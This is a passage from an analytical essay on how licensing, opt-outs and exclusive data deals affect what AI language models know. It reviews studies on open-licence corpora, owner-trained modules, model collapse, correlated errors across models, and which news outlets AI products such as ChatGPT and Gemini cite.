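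A developer could also train only on text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions and Wikipedia. They then trained models of the same design, with 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from either a filtered version of this collection or one of several others.

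The model trained on open text averaged 40.8% on a set of knowledge and common-sense tests, compared with 43.7% for the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. The open-text model did about as well on academic questions but much worse (39.9% against 48.2%) on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an everyday situation is likely to continue. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the open text has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. This supports Sag's view that licences from large publishers can't replace the rest of the web.

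Kandpal and colleagues also trained larger models, with 7 billion weights. After a trillion tokens, their open-text model averaged 54.7% on 11 tests, against 53.4% for Meta's first Llama model of the same size, which trained on a similar amount of text. This comparison is less controlled because the two models differ in more than their data. Despite the similar averages, the open-text model was far ahead on programming and far behind on HellaSwag.

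News made up only 0.04% of the model's training text and came from about 20 outlets, including Global Voices and the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. A model can evidently match Llama on these tests with almost no journalism. But none of the tests includes questions about what happened in a particular town last year, so the result is weak evidence about what journalism adds to a model's knowledge.

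Open text is also limited in quantity. After filtering, the collection holds roughly 460 billion distinct tokens, so training a version on two trillion meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. That version averaged 57.4%, while Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 71.3% after training on 36 trillion tokens. Much of that gap probably comes from the amount of training, but a developer restricted to open licences would struggle to find that much text.

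### Larger models and whole subjects

Larger models memorise more, so they could lose more when an owner withdraws its data. But they could also be better at learning the same facts from a few copies elsewhere, and so lose less. Some recent work is relevant, but no published experiment seems to settle which effect is larger at the scale of the leading models.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open models whose training data left out text from sites that block crawlers today, even when the text came from older crawls. This removed about 4% of the multilingual web text and a larger share of the English text. A big project can therefore obey opt-outs, but comparing Apertus with another developer's model wouldn't show what Apertus lost by doing so, because the two would differ in many other ways.

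In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text to test a way of keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Their largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to do as well on medicine as an unfiltered one.

Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found a difference of only about two points when they left out major medical sites. The two studies used different measures, but their results probably differ mainly because Rathi and Radford removed medical content wherever it appeared. An owner can withdraw only its own text, so Rathi and Radford's result shows what would happen if nearly every medical source closed at once. It is weak evidence of what losing one journal would do.

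*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found signs that filters that remove low-quality pages become less useful as computing power grows, because they leave the model with less to learn from. If so, a rich developer that loses an owner's text may be able to recover some general ability by training on pages that smaller developers would filter out.

### Modules that owners train themselves

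*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed for data owners who are willing to help improve it but not to hand over their data. A developer first trains a public model and gives each owner a copy. Each owner then trains a new module alongside the public one on its own computers. The public module stays fixed so that modules from different owners will later work together. The developer then combines the modules without seeing any owner's data.

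As the combined model processes each token, a component called a router chooses the most suitable modules. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of the token and $M_i(x)$ is the output of module $i$, the combined output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i M_i(x),$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen modules (four in the final version) and the weights $w_i$ depend on how closely $x$ matches a summary of each owner's data. To withdraw, an owner has its module and summary deleted, and nobody needs to retrain the rest.

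Shi and colleagues tested this with a public model of 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. They added seven modules, each trained on 50 billion tokens of text that stood in for closed data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 41%, but in its table for the full model, the average score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, an improvement of 24%.

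| Tests | Public model | With the seven modules |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing news articles | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General questions and reading | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| Average of all 11 categories | 42.4 | 52.4 |

Mathematics and programming account for just over half of the total improvement. Scores on the general questions, which include trivia, rose by one point. The closed data seems to have improved skills much more than factual knowledge. Even the gain in skills may not reflect the data that real owners hold, because much of the "closed" code and academic text is openly available. The combined model is also much larger, with 37 billion weights, so its size may explain part of the improvement.

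Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news articles but hardly affected unrelated tasks. The module represented the entire news industry, so this experiment also removed a whole class of content. A test with one module per newspaper would be more informative about exclusive deals, but Shi and colleagues did not run one.

The method could make training licences more flexible. An owner could supply the same module to every developer that uses the same public model, or withdraw it when a contract ends, much as it can withdraw an article from a retrieval index. The owner would have to accept that attackers might extract a small share of its documents. When Shi and colleagues attacked the model with the mathematics module, they recovered near-copies of 0.7% of the documents they tried, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on them.

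Memory is another obstacle. *FlexMoRE* (2026), a later version of the idea, points out that full-size modules need too much of it and replaces some with smaller ones. A model with a separate module for each of several thousand newspapers still seems a long way off.

### What retrieval could restore

The models in these comparisons had to answer from their weights or from a passage in the question. People increasingly use assistants that can search, and *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval makes accuracy depend less on how many training documents mention a fact.

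Fan and colleagues ran a check that gives some idea of how much retrieval can help. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered 91.7% of their Times questions correctly without the articles and 99.0% with them. It had also written the questions, which may have given it an advantage, but OpenAI's GPT-4o got 89.8% without the articles. These models may have trained on the Times, learned the facts elsewhere or guessed well from the wording. Whatever the reason, their scores are so far above the small models' 27–29% that the small models are a poor guide to what a leading developer would lose.

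Retrieval can make up for missing training data only if the developer is allowed to fetch the article or another report of the same facts. If an owner refuses to allow training on its articles but sells a developer access to them for answering questions, the users of that developer's assistant therefore lose little.

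## Experiments that divide data among several models

Leaving an archive out of a model's training data reduces what that model knows. But if several models each leave out something different, they may stop making the same mistakes. When every developer trains on the same text, every model can learn the same errors, and a person who asks a second assistant may get the same wrong answer. Researchers call this a monoculture, after farmland with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Exclusive data might prevent it by making models differ, though each model's knowledge would be narrower.

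### Shared algorithms and shared errors

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In its model, two firms hire from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with its own human screener or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms take turns in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

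Suppose two firms screen the same applicants, one of whom is outstanding. A human screener identifies that applicant 60% of the time, and an algorithm does so 80% of the time. If each firm uses its own independent human screener, at least one firm identifies the applicant 84% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the figure is 80%, because they always miss the applicant together. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival uses. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the outstanding applicant 40% of the time with the algorithm and 36% with a human screener. If the rival uses a human screener, the figures are 56% and 42%.

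Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases are common in theory. Under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though together they would hire better people if neither used it. Roughly, the conditions are that an independent opinion leads to a better hire than taking the next name on the same list, and that a firm gains when its competitor is less accurate. They did not test the result on real hiring data.

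The harm may also be small, as in this example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a hiring market it modeled and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare" there, but it did not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. The same arithmetic applies to someone who consults two AI models only if that person can tell which answer is right.

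Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested the "component-sharing hypothesis" that building systems from the same data, or from the same underlying model, makes them tend to fail the same people. They divided the fraction of people whom every system gets wrong by the fraction expected if the errors were independent. For example, if two systems each err on 10% of people, both would be expected to err on 1% by chance. If both actually err on 3%, the ratio is 3.

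The data-sharing test used small models trained on records such as German credit contracts and American census responses. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from its own random sample of the same size. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, though in some of the census runs it made no difference or lowered it. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two arrangements, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the effect.

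This result supports the idea that common data produces common errors, but it is weaker evidence about exclusive deals. The models with separate records used two or three times as much data in total, so no model had to give up any data. The gap also closed as the samples grew, because large random samples of one population are nearly alike. Exclusive archives on different subjects, such as sports and medicine, would stay different at any size.

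Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained systems to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Systems trained only on those photographs failed together more often than systems adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a much larger collection of images. They suggest this is probably because CLIP's broader training kept the adapted systems from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, some shared errors come from narrow data, and restricting access to data could make them worse. The results for text were closer to the hypothesis, since systems that left a shared language model unchanged had more failures in common than systems that retrained it.

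### Model collapse

Differences between models could matter more as developers train on text that other models wrote. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry survey of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025. A detector flagged some AI-generated text in 74% of them. Detectors make mistakes, but a developer that crawls the web today is collecting a lot of model output.

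Model collapse is the decline of models trained on such output. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare content disappears, and a late one, in which a model's output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data. If one text in a hundred mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A successor trained only on those texts could not learn it, and neither could later generations trained only on the successor's output. Even if some of the texts do mention the fact, it can still disappear in a later generation.

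Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is in practice. *Context Collapse* reports a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stops a model from improving as its training corpus grows. But Liu and Han list studies in which models avoided collapse because each generation added model output to the human text instead of replacing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of human data the standard remedy. Publishers can therefore sell new work, because old crawls don't cover recent events.

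### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different models resists collapse better than a single model. They began with identical copies of a small language model, either Meta's OPT-125M or OpenAI's GPT-2, each with about 125 million weights. They then randomly divided 7,500 passages from Wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, among one, two, four or 16 copies.

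Each copy trained on its share, then received the same passages as prompts and wrote a continuation of each. Hodel and West pooled the continuations, shuffled them, divided them equally among the models and trained the models again. They did this for ten rounds. After the first round, the models in the main experiment trained only on model output. The total amount of text stayed the same, so each model in a larger group got less text.

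They measured performance by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Hodel and West tested every model on the same unseen Wikipedia text and averaged the results within each group.

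| Models | Passages per model | Performance in the first round | Perplexity by the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | Best | Rising quickly |
| 2 | 3,750 | Second | Rising |
| 4 | 1,875 | Third | Nearly steady |
| 16 | About 470 | Worst | Falling |

A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models did best with both OPT and GPT-2. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and it was still rising when Hodel and West ran the OPT models for 20 rounds.

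Their explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles what it would write anyway, and too much training on such text makes the model worse. Another model's output is more likely to contain something new. They also checked simpler explanations, but neither changing how much text a single model trained on nor adding a second model trained on the same text reproduced the differences between groups.

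Repeated training seems to cause some of the damage by itself. When Hodel and West retrained a single OPT model on the same human-written passages every round, it declined about as much as one that trained on its own output. Going over a small dataset too many times may therefore explain much of OPT's decline. GPT-2 declined more on its own output than on the human-written passages.

Hodel and West use "epistemic diversity" to mean the number of equally common models, which they calculate with the Hill–Shannon formula. They did not count the distinct claims those models make. Average perplexity is closer to a measure of breadth, but it is a rough one because a model can predict Wikipedia's style well without knowing many facts. The experiment therefore suggests that differences between models can protect each model's breadth over time, but it does not measure the models' combined coverage.

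They then varied the conditions:

- With models of about 350 million weights, the best number over ten rounds rose from four to 16, the largest number they tried. A single larger model also deteriorated more than a single small one. More than doubling the data had no consistent effect on the best number.
- Replacing 10% of the model output with human text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the gaps between groups. The best number hardly changed.
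- The main experiment used a temperature of 0, at which a model avoids random choices when it writes. A temperature of 0.5 changed almost nothing, and 1.0 helped the single model slightly. At 2.0, perplexity rose sharply in the early rounds, and the larger groups did much worse. The best number again changed little.

The 10% variant is the most relevant to real developers, who keep training on human text. Since even this small share narrowed the gaps, a larger share might remove most of the advantage of dividing the data.

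### Dividing data by owner

Hodel and West divided their passages at random, so each model got a little of everything. Owners divide data by subject, language and viewpoint, which makes models more different, and some evidence suggests it also makes a group of models better. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) trained groups of models on eight kinds of text and combined their predictions. A group in which each model specialised in one kind did much better than a group trained on random portions. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) found that models trained on data sorted by subject beat a single model trained with the same computing power, while models trained on random portions did much worse than the single model.

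These systems combine their specialists, but someone who subscribes to one assistant gets only one specialist. Dividing data by subject therefore helps people who can send each question to the right model and leaves everyone else worse off.

One of Hodel and West's additional tests has the same limitation. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the Penn Treebank, which contains Wall Street Journal text, and compared them with a single model trained on both. The two specialized models had lower perplexity from the first round, but the researchers tested each one only on its own kind of text.

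In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) came closer to the situation of competing developers. They gave three models of 350 million weights different private datasets: science questions, school mathematics problems and a second set of school science questions. All three models could also use a public collection of books. In each of 15 rounds, every model trained on 12,500 examples, a mixture of its private data, the public data and the three models' pooled output.

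Without the pooled output, each model did worse on the others' subjects. In one case, a model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on another model's task was about 3, a perplexity of about 20. Once the model also trained on pooled output, its loss fell to about 2, a perplexity of about 7, and matched that of the model that owned the data. Each model became broader and more like the others.

Knowledge from exclusive data can thus leak through a model's published answers, much as it leaks through rival newspapers. It probably leaked more easily in this experiment than it would on the web, because Vu and colleagues prompted the models with questions from the private datasets. On the web, people may never post an answer that contains a real archive's rarest facts.

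Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, worked out how quickly such exchange removes differences. Let $V_{\text{data}}$ be the variance between the models' own datasets and $V_{\text{out}}$ the variance between their outputs once the models settle down. In the simplest case,

$$V_{\text{out}} \le \frac{V_{\text{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu)^2},$$

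where $\lambda$ is the weight of synthetic data relative to real data and $\mu$ measures how closely the models are linked. If four models each draw equally on the output of all four, $\mu$ is 1. If they also give synthetic and real data equal weight, $\lambda$ is 1, and at most a quarter of the original variance remains. With a quarter as much synthetic data as real data, up to 64% remains.

Wei and colleagues then tested four image generators. One trained on all ten categories of a picture collection, while the others each trained on only two or three, such as cats and deer. More synthetic data and closer links between the models generally made them more alike, as the formula predicts. Models that trained alone also produced varied output, but largely because they were deteriorating in different ways, so a measured difference between models does not always mean that they differ in useful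 knowledge.

### Who still has human data

In Hodel and West's main experiment, every model lost access to human text after the first round. But a developer with a licence to an archive can train on it again for as long as the contract lasts. That makes collapse less likely, so dividing data among models is less useful as a protection. Collapse is a greater danger for developers that have no licences and rely on a web full of model output.

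Models without human data might still avoid collapse if they learn from models that have it. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, proved for some standard statistical models that errors stay under control if every model receives information from a reliable source, directly or through other models. But a model that receives such information can still collapse if it also keeps learning from another model that has no link to a reliable source.

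Wu and colleagues mention licensing as one reason developers have access to different data, but their proof assumes that all models have the same learning target and that natural sources represent it accurately. A link to a sports archive would technically meet the condition without teaching a model any medicine. The theorem is therefore much more reassuring about general quality than about specialist knowledge.

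### Unequal shares

The models in Hodel and West's groups had equal shares of the text, but a few companies dominate the market. Liu and Han cite a survey estimating that three providers receive 88% of what American enterprises spend on access to language models. To test the effect of such concentration, they trained eight open models of 1 to 3 billion weights for five generations on a common pool of the models' writing. They varied the share of the pool written by one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, from an equal eighth to 90%.

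When the models wrote equal shares of the pool, their style deteriorated together. Common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand, although no model began to repeat itself. Giving Phi-2 a larger share brought the other models no closer to its style than an equal share did. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the main effect was to slow the decline by about two and a half generations. The decline slowed less or not at all when either of two other models wrote half the pool, so the result depends on which model dominates.

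Human text in the pool also delayed the decline. When Phi-2 supplied half of the model-written text, the delay was 0.7 generations if a quarter of the pool was human-written and 1.7 generations if half of the pool was.

Of the 2026 results, this comes closest to contradicting Hodel and West, who found that concentration made decline faster. But Hodel and West divided the text among different numbers of models, while Liu and Han varied who wrote a pool of text that all eight models read. Liu and Han also measured style, not knowledge. No one seems to have published a direct replication of Hodel and West's experiment with larger models.

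Unequal shares probably weaken the case for exclusive data, because the developers left without archives differ little from one another. It is harder to tell how the small size of the models in all these experiments affects the case. Hodel and West's larger models benefited more from dividing the data, but even those had only about 350 million weights, and a leading model may learn a fact from far fewer copies than these models need.

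### Whether models need closed data to differ

Developers could also build different models from open data by each training on a different part of it. But each has a reason to use all the data, because the model that did so performed best at first in Hodel and West's experiment. A company that trained on less would fall behind its competitors now, while the benefit would come several generations later and be shared with those competitors. As with Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms, each company can make the best choice for itself and leave the group worse off.

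Exclusive contracts would force developers to build different models, but would also prevent anyone from building the broadest one. Hodel and West propose subsidies for models that specialise in less common data or serve minority communities, and want regulators to monitor how similar models are. Subsidies could pay for specialised models without stopping other developers from using the same archives.

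## What deployed AI systems say and which sources they use

The leading developers already train on different mixtures of data, some of it licensed and some their own. Outsiders can't examine those mixtures, but they can ask finished models the same questions and compare the answers, or count which publications AI products cite. Most studies that compare answers use questions a model could learn to answer from open sources, so they are better evidence of how similar models are than of how closed data affects them.

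### Variety within one model

Wright and colleagues applied their claim-counting method to 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025. These were versions of OpenAI's GPT and open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The 155 topics included general ones, such as democracy, as well as events and public figures from 12 countries. The systems generated 1.7 million responses containing about 70 million claims. Each score describes the variety within one model, so the study doesn't measure how much the models differ from one another.

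Diversity rose over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the biggest increases in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Many websites began blocking AI crawlers during the same years. If this reduced the variety of the models' answers, other changes more than offset the loss, at least on these topics. But Wright and colleagues chose well-documented topics with reasonably complete English Wikipedia articles, and an exclusive archive would matter more for obscure subjects.

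Every system still produced less varied claims than a simple web search. The top Google results for each topic, up to 40 pages, had an average diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse system. The true gap is probably larger, because the correction for sample size understates the variety of the web pages. A person who reads 40 pages about the Berlin Wall will find more distinct claims than one who asks GPT-5 about it in 200 different ways. Hardly anyone does either, so the result matters more for what a whole population of users reads than for one person's question.

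Retrieval closed part of the gap. Giving a model passages from the top 20 search results raised its diversity by about 657 on average, from about 940. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied. If blocks and exclusive licences left a developer with less varied pages to retrieve, its product's answers would probably become less varied too.

Small models scored highest for the variety of their claims, averaging about 1,129, followed by medium-sized models at about 910 and large ones at about 724. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models, which memorise more, keep repeating the same claims. If so, a model can know more while giving less varied answers. Small models may also invent more claims, which would raise their scores.

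The models also reflected English sources more than local ones. Wright and colleagues asked them in English about topics from eight other countries. For five of those countries, the answers represented English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language edition, and for none did they represent the local edition significantly better. Developers can freely use every edition of Wikipedia, so closed data can't be the main reason for this gap.

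Kirsten and colleagues also found that models gave a narrow range of answers where the data is open. They asked ten models to name or write about a well-known member of one of six professions, and repeated each request 100 times. The models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Over ten answers to the same request, a model named two to four different people on average. Asking it for someone else after each answer added only about two names per request.

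This experiment mostly measures variety within a model, but it also gives a rough figure for how much a set of models covers. Together, the ten models named between 2% and 24% of the people on each list, depending on the profession. These figures reflect only the models' answers, and their knowledge is certainly broader. Different models also named different people most often, so someone who consulted several would find some extra variety that doesn't come from exclusive data.

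### How alike different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) directly compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as one for a social media motto. The study collected 50 responses from each model to each request, converted every response to an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and calculated how similar the embeddings were. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1.

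The average similarity between responses from a single model exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some responses shared wording. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto, and when asked to advertise phone cases, both DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest that developers may share data sources or train on other models' output.

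These scores are less striking against a fairer baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70–0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models.

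Some of the repetition within models survives this test. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61% of the pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of the pairs with different ideas. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses to a request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the number would be one if every model gave its own distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if responses didn't depend on which model wrote them. Eight is closer to one, though nobody knows what number to expect from 25 human writers.

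The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may just reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of them.

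Questions with right answers are a better test of what a model knows than requests for mottos and metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic and professional subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

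Models can agree on wrong answers without sharing data. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on many of them too. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, because two accurate models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. This could help explain why better models seem to share more errors.

Products sold under different brands can also have a common origin. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. If such products share an underlying model, a user who checks one against the other learns almost nothing, and counting brands overstates the number of different models.

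How much people could gain from using several models depends on how often all of them fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this with leading models from the first half of 2026. On a hard set of multiple-choice questions, the best of 15 models got 85% right, but at least one of the 15 was right 97% of the time. On an easier mixture of tests, the figures were 92.3% and 96.7%. Part of the gap between the best model and all 15 combined is luck, since some models will guess the right option.

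Users would also struggle to obtain this gain, because they would have to know which model to believe. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question on the easier tests, and none reliably did better than always using the best overall model. For one of them, Chen described every model's strengths to GPT-5 mini and let it choose, and it chose the best overall model every time.

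Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). The rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together was only 2.1%. Comparing models two at a time, as Kim and colleagues did, can therefore understate how often every model on the market fails on the same problem.

Chen's results also give a rough indication of whether developers' choices, including their data, make models different. Two models' errors were only slightly more correlated if the models had the same developer. The correlation was 0.53 for the same developer and 0.46 for different developers on the easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder test. But developers have little need for licensed archives to teach a model algebra, so exclusive data could have a large effect on models' historical or local knowledge without that effect appearing in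 these tests.

### Which news outlets AI products cite

It is easier to connect what AI systems can access with what they say when the subject is news, because many publishers' blocks and deals are public and AI products display links to their sources. *Revealed* (IPPR, 2026) reports a small test in which the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and analysed more than 2,500 links. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, the test ran in October and November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions. IPPR counted only links within the text of an answer, because a product may add links at the end that it didn't use.

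| Product | Most-cited news outlet | That outlet's share of news links | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 0% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

Each product drew heavily on one outlet, though not always the same one. A person who used only ChatGPT or Gemini would have seen no links to the BBC, Britain's most popular news source, but could have found some by also using Perplexity. The results don't measure the range of facts or opinions in the answers, since two outlets may report the same events in much the same way.

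IPPR calculated the BBC's 52.5% for AI Overviews from only the 61 questions, out of 100, for which Google produced an overview. The BBC therefore appeared in 32 overviews, compared with 36 Perplexity answers.

IPPR wants AI companies to pay for news under collective licences, and it wants public money for an AI news service led by the BBC. Its interest in promoting these policies is a reason to look for other evidence before accepting its explanation of its counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. IPPR also acknowledges that the sources an AI product cites "can change overnight".

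Larger studies also find that products differ. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers by AI search systems from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The answers came from a website where people compare two systems' responses to the same question. About 9% of the citations were to news. The three companies' models cited different outlets, but each company's news citations were concentrated on a small number of outlets.

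Yang also found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news significantly affected which answer people preferred. If users don't favor better sourcing, competition may do little to widen the range of sources AI products use. A developer that loses access to a good newspaper may lose few customers, which would help explain why few developers seem willing to pay for exclusivity.

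### Blocks, licences and the Guardian

The results for the BBC fit its access rules fairly well. The BBC asks AI crawlers to stay away, and its content didn't appear in ChatGPT or Gemini. It did appear in Google's AI Overviews, probably because Google's opt-out for publishers covered Gemini but not AI Overviews at the time.

Perplexity was the exception and often cited the BBC despite the block. The BBC had threatened to sue it over this in June 2025, and Cloudflare has accused it of using disguised crawlers. Perplexity says that it respects robots.txt but gets some pages from other companies' crawlers, and that it has updated its agreements with them. So the same block kept the BBC out of some products but not others, depending on how each developer obtained its pages.

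City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI's reply to the test. OpenAI said that it respects "the choice of publishers like BBC News" to keep their content out of ChatGPT's answers, and that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and displays links to them. The BBC is therefore absent from ChatGPT's answers because it chose to opt out and OpenAI honoured that choice.

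The effect of licences is much harder to establish. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* describes the Financial Times and the Guardian as licensed outlets that some AI products rely on heavily. OpenAI pays the Guardian to use short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT, and the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. But payment may not explain this prominence, because the Guardian also appeared in 53% of answers from Gemini, which OpenAI's licence doesn't cover.

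The comparison with Gemini would be most informative if Google had no arrangement with the Guardian at the time, which isn't certain. In December 2025, Google announced in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* (Stein and Zaidi, 2025) that the Guardian was one of the publishers in a paid AI pilot. The announcement came after the test, and the features it describes, such as AI summaries of articles, are for Google News. Google lists other partners, including the Associated Press, as supplying up-to-date information to the Gemini app.

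Google may have been paying the Guardian before that. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that the pilot builds on existing partnerships, most of which belong to a scheme called Google News Showcase. Since 2020 that scheme has paid publishers around the world at least $1 billion, nominally for a place in Google News. So the Guardian probably had some commercial relationship with Google by the end of 2025, but there is no public sign of a licence for Gemini's answers during the test. (OpenAI's reply also described it as "the only major AI company" with partnerships with leading British publishers, which seems to overlook Google's pilot.)

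If Gemini cited the Guardian without such a licence, the most likely reason is that the Guardian publishes a great deal and has no paywall. Those features would also make it prominent in ChatGPT, even without a deal.

The same test also shows that a licence alone is not enough to make an outlet prominent. News Corp's deal with OpenAI covers the Sun, a British tabloid, but only 1% of ChatGPT's answers cited it. The Telegraph appeared in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. The Sun's result doesn't prove that its licence had no effect, because a tabloid may have less relevant coverage for many of the questions.

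In Canada, by contrast, no news organisation had a licensing deal with a major AI company in early 2026, and the largest publishers were suing. For their *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 140 recent Canadian articles with web search switched on. Of the responses, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site. Paywalls made little difference. The products covered the content of 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, often by finding the same story elsewhere.

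A large amount of unlicensed journalism thus reaches users, although only 28% of the responses named a Canadian source in the text. The missing licences may matter less to a reader who wants to know what happened than to the unpaid publisher.

### Before and after a deal

A more convincing test would compare the same newspaper before and after it signs a contract. But a publisher often changes its crawler rules at about the same time. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that 484 sites removed explicit restrictions on OpenAI's crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.). If such a site then appears more often in ChatGPT, the cause may be that ChatGPT can now read pages it couldn't before, rather than the payment.

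The contracts also make links harder to interpret, because some require OpenAI to link directly to the publisher when ChatGPT uses its content. More links after a deal might mean that ChatGPT uses the publisher more, or only that it now credits material it was already using.

Suppose a newspaper appears in 10% of ChatGPT's news answers before it signs a deal with OpenAI and in 30% afterwards. Over the same months, its share in Gemini, which the deal doesn't cover, rises from 10% to 15% because it has published several scoops. Subtracting Gemini's 5-point rise from ChatGPT's 20-point rise leaves 15 points that the scoops don't explain. If the newspaper also unblocked OpenAI's crawler when it signed, those 15 points combine the effects of access, payment and any duty to link.

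A second newspaper that unblocked the crawler without signing a deal would help separate the effect of access from the effect of the contract. If its share in ChatGPT rose by 12 points more than its share in Gemini, access would account for most of the first newspaper's gain, and the contract for about three points. The two newspapers would need to be similar, and the researchers would have to ask the same kinds of question throughout, starting before the deal. Starting that early would be difficult because negotiations are usually secret.

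No study with this design seems to exist yet. The available comparisons of licensed and unlicensed outlets mostly cover one period, and the outlets also differ in size, subject, paywalls and reputation. The comparisons show which outlets appear often, but not whether an outlet such as the Guardian does so because of its licence or because of these other differences.

### What a product loses without the BBC

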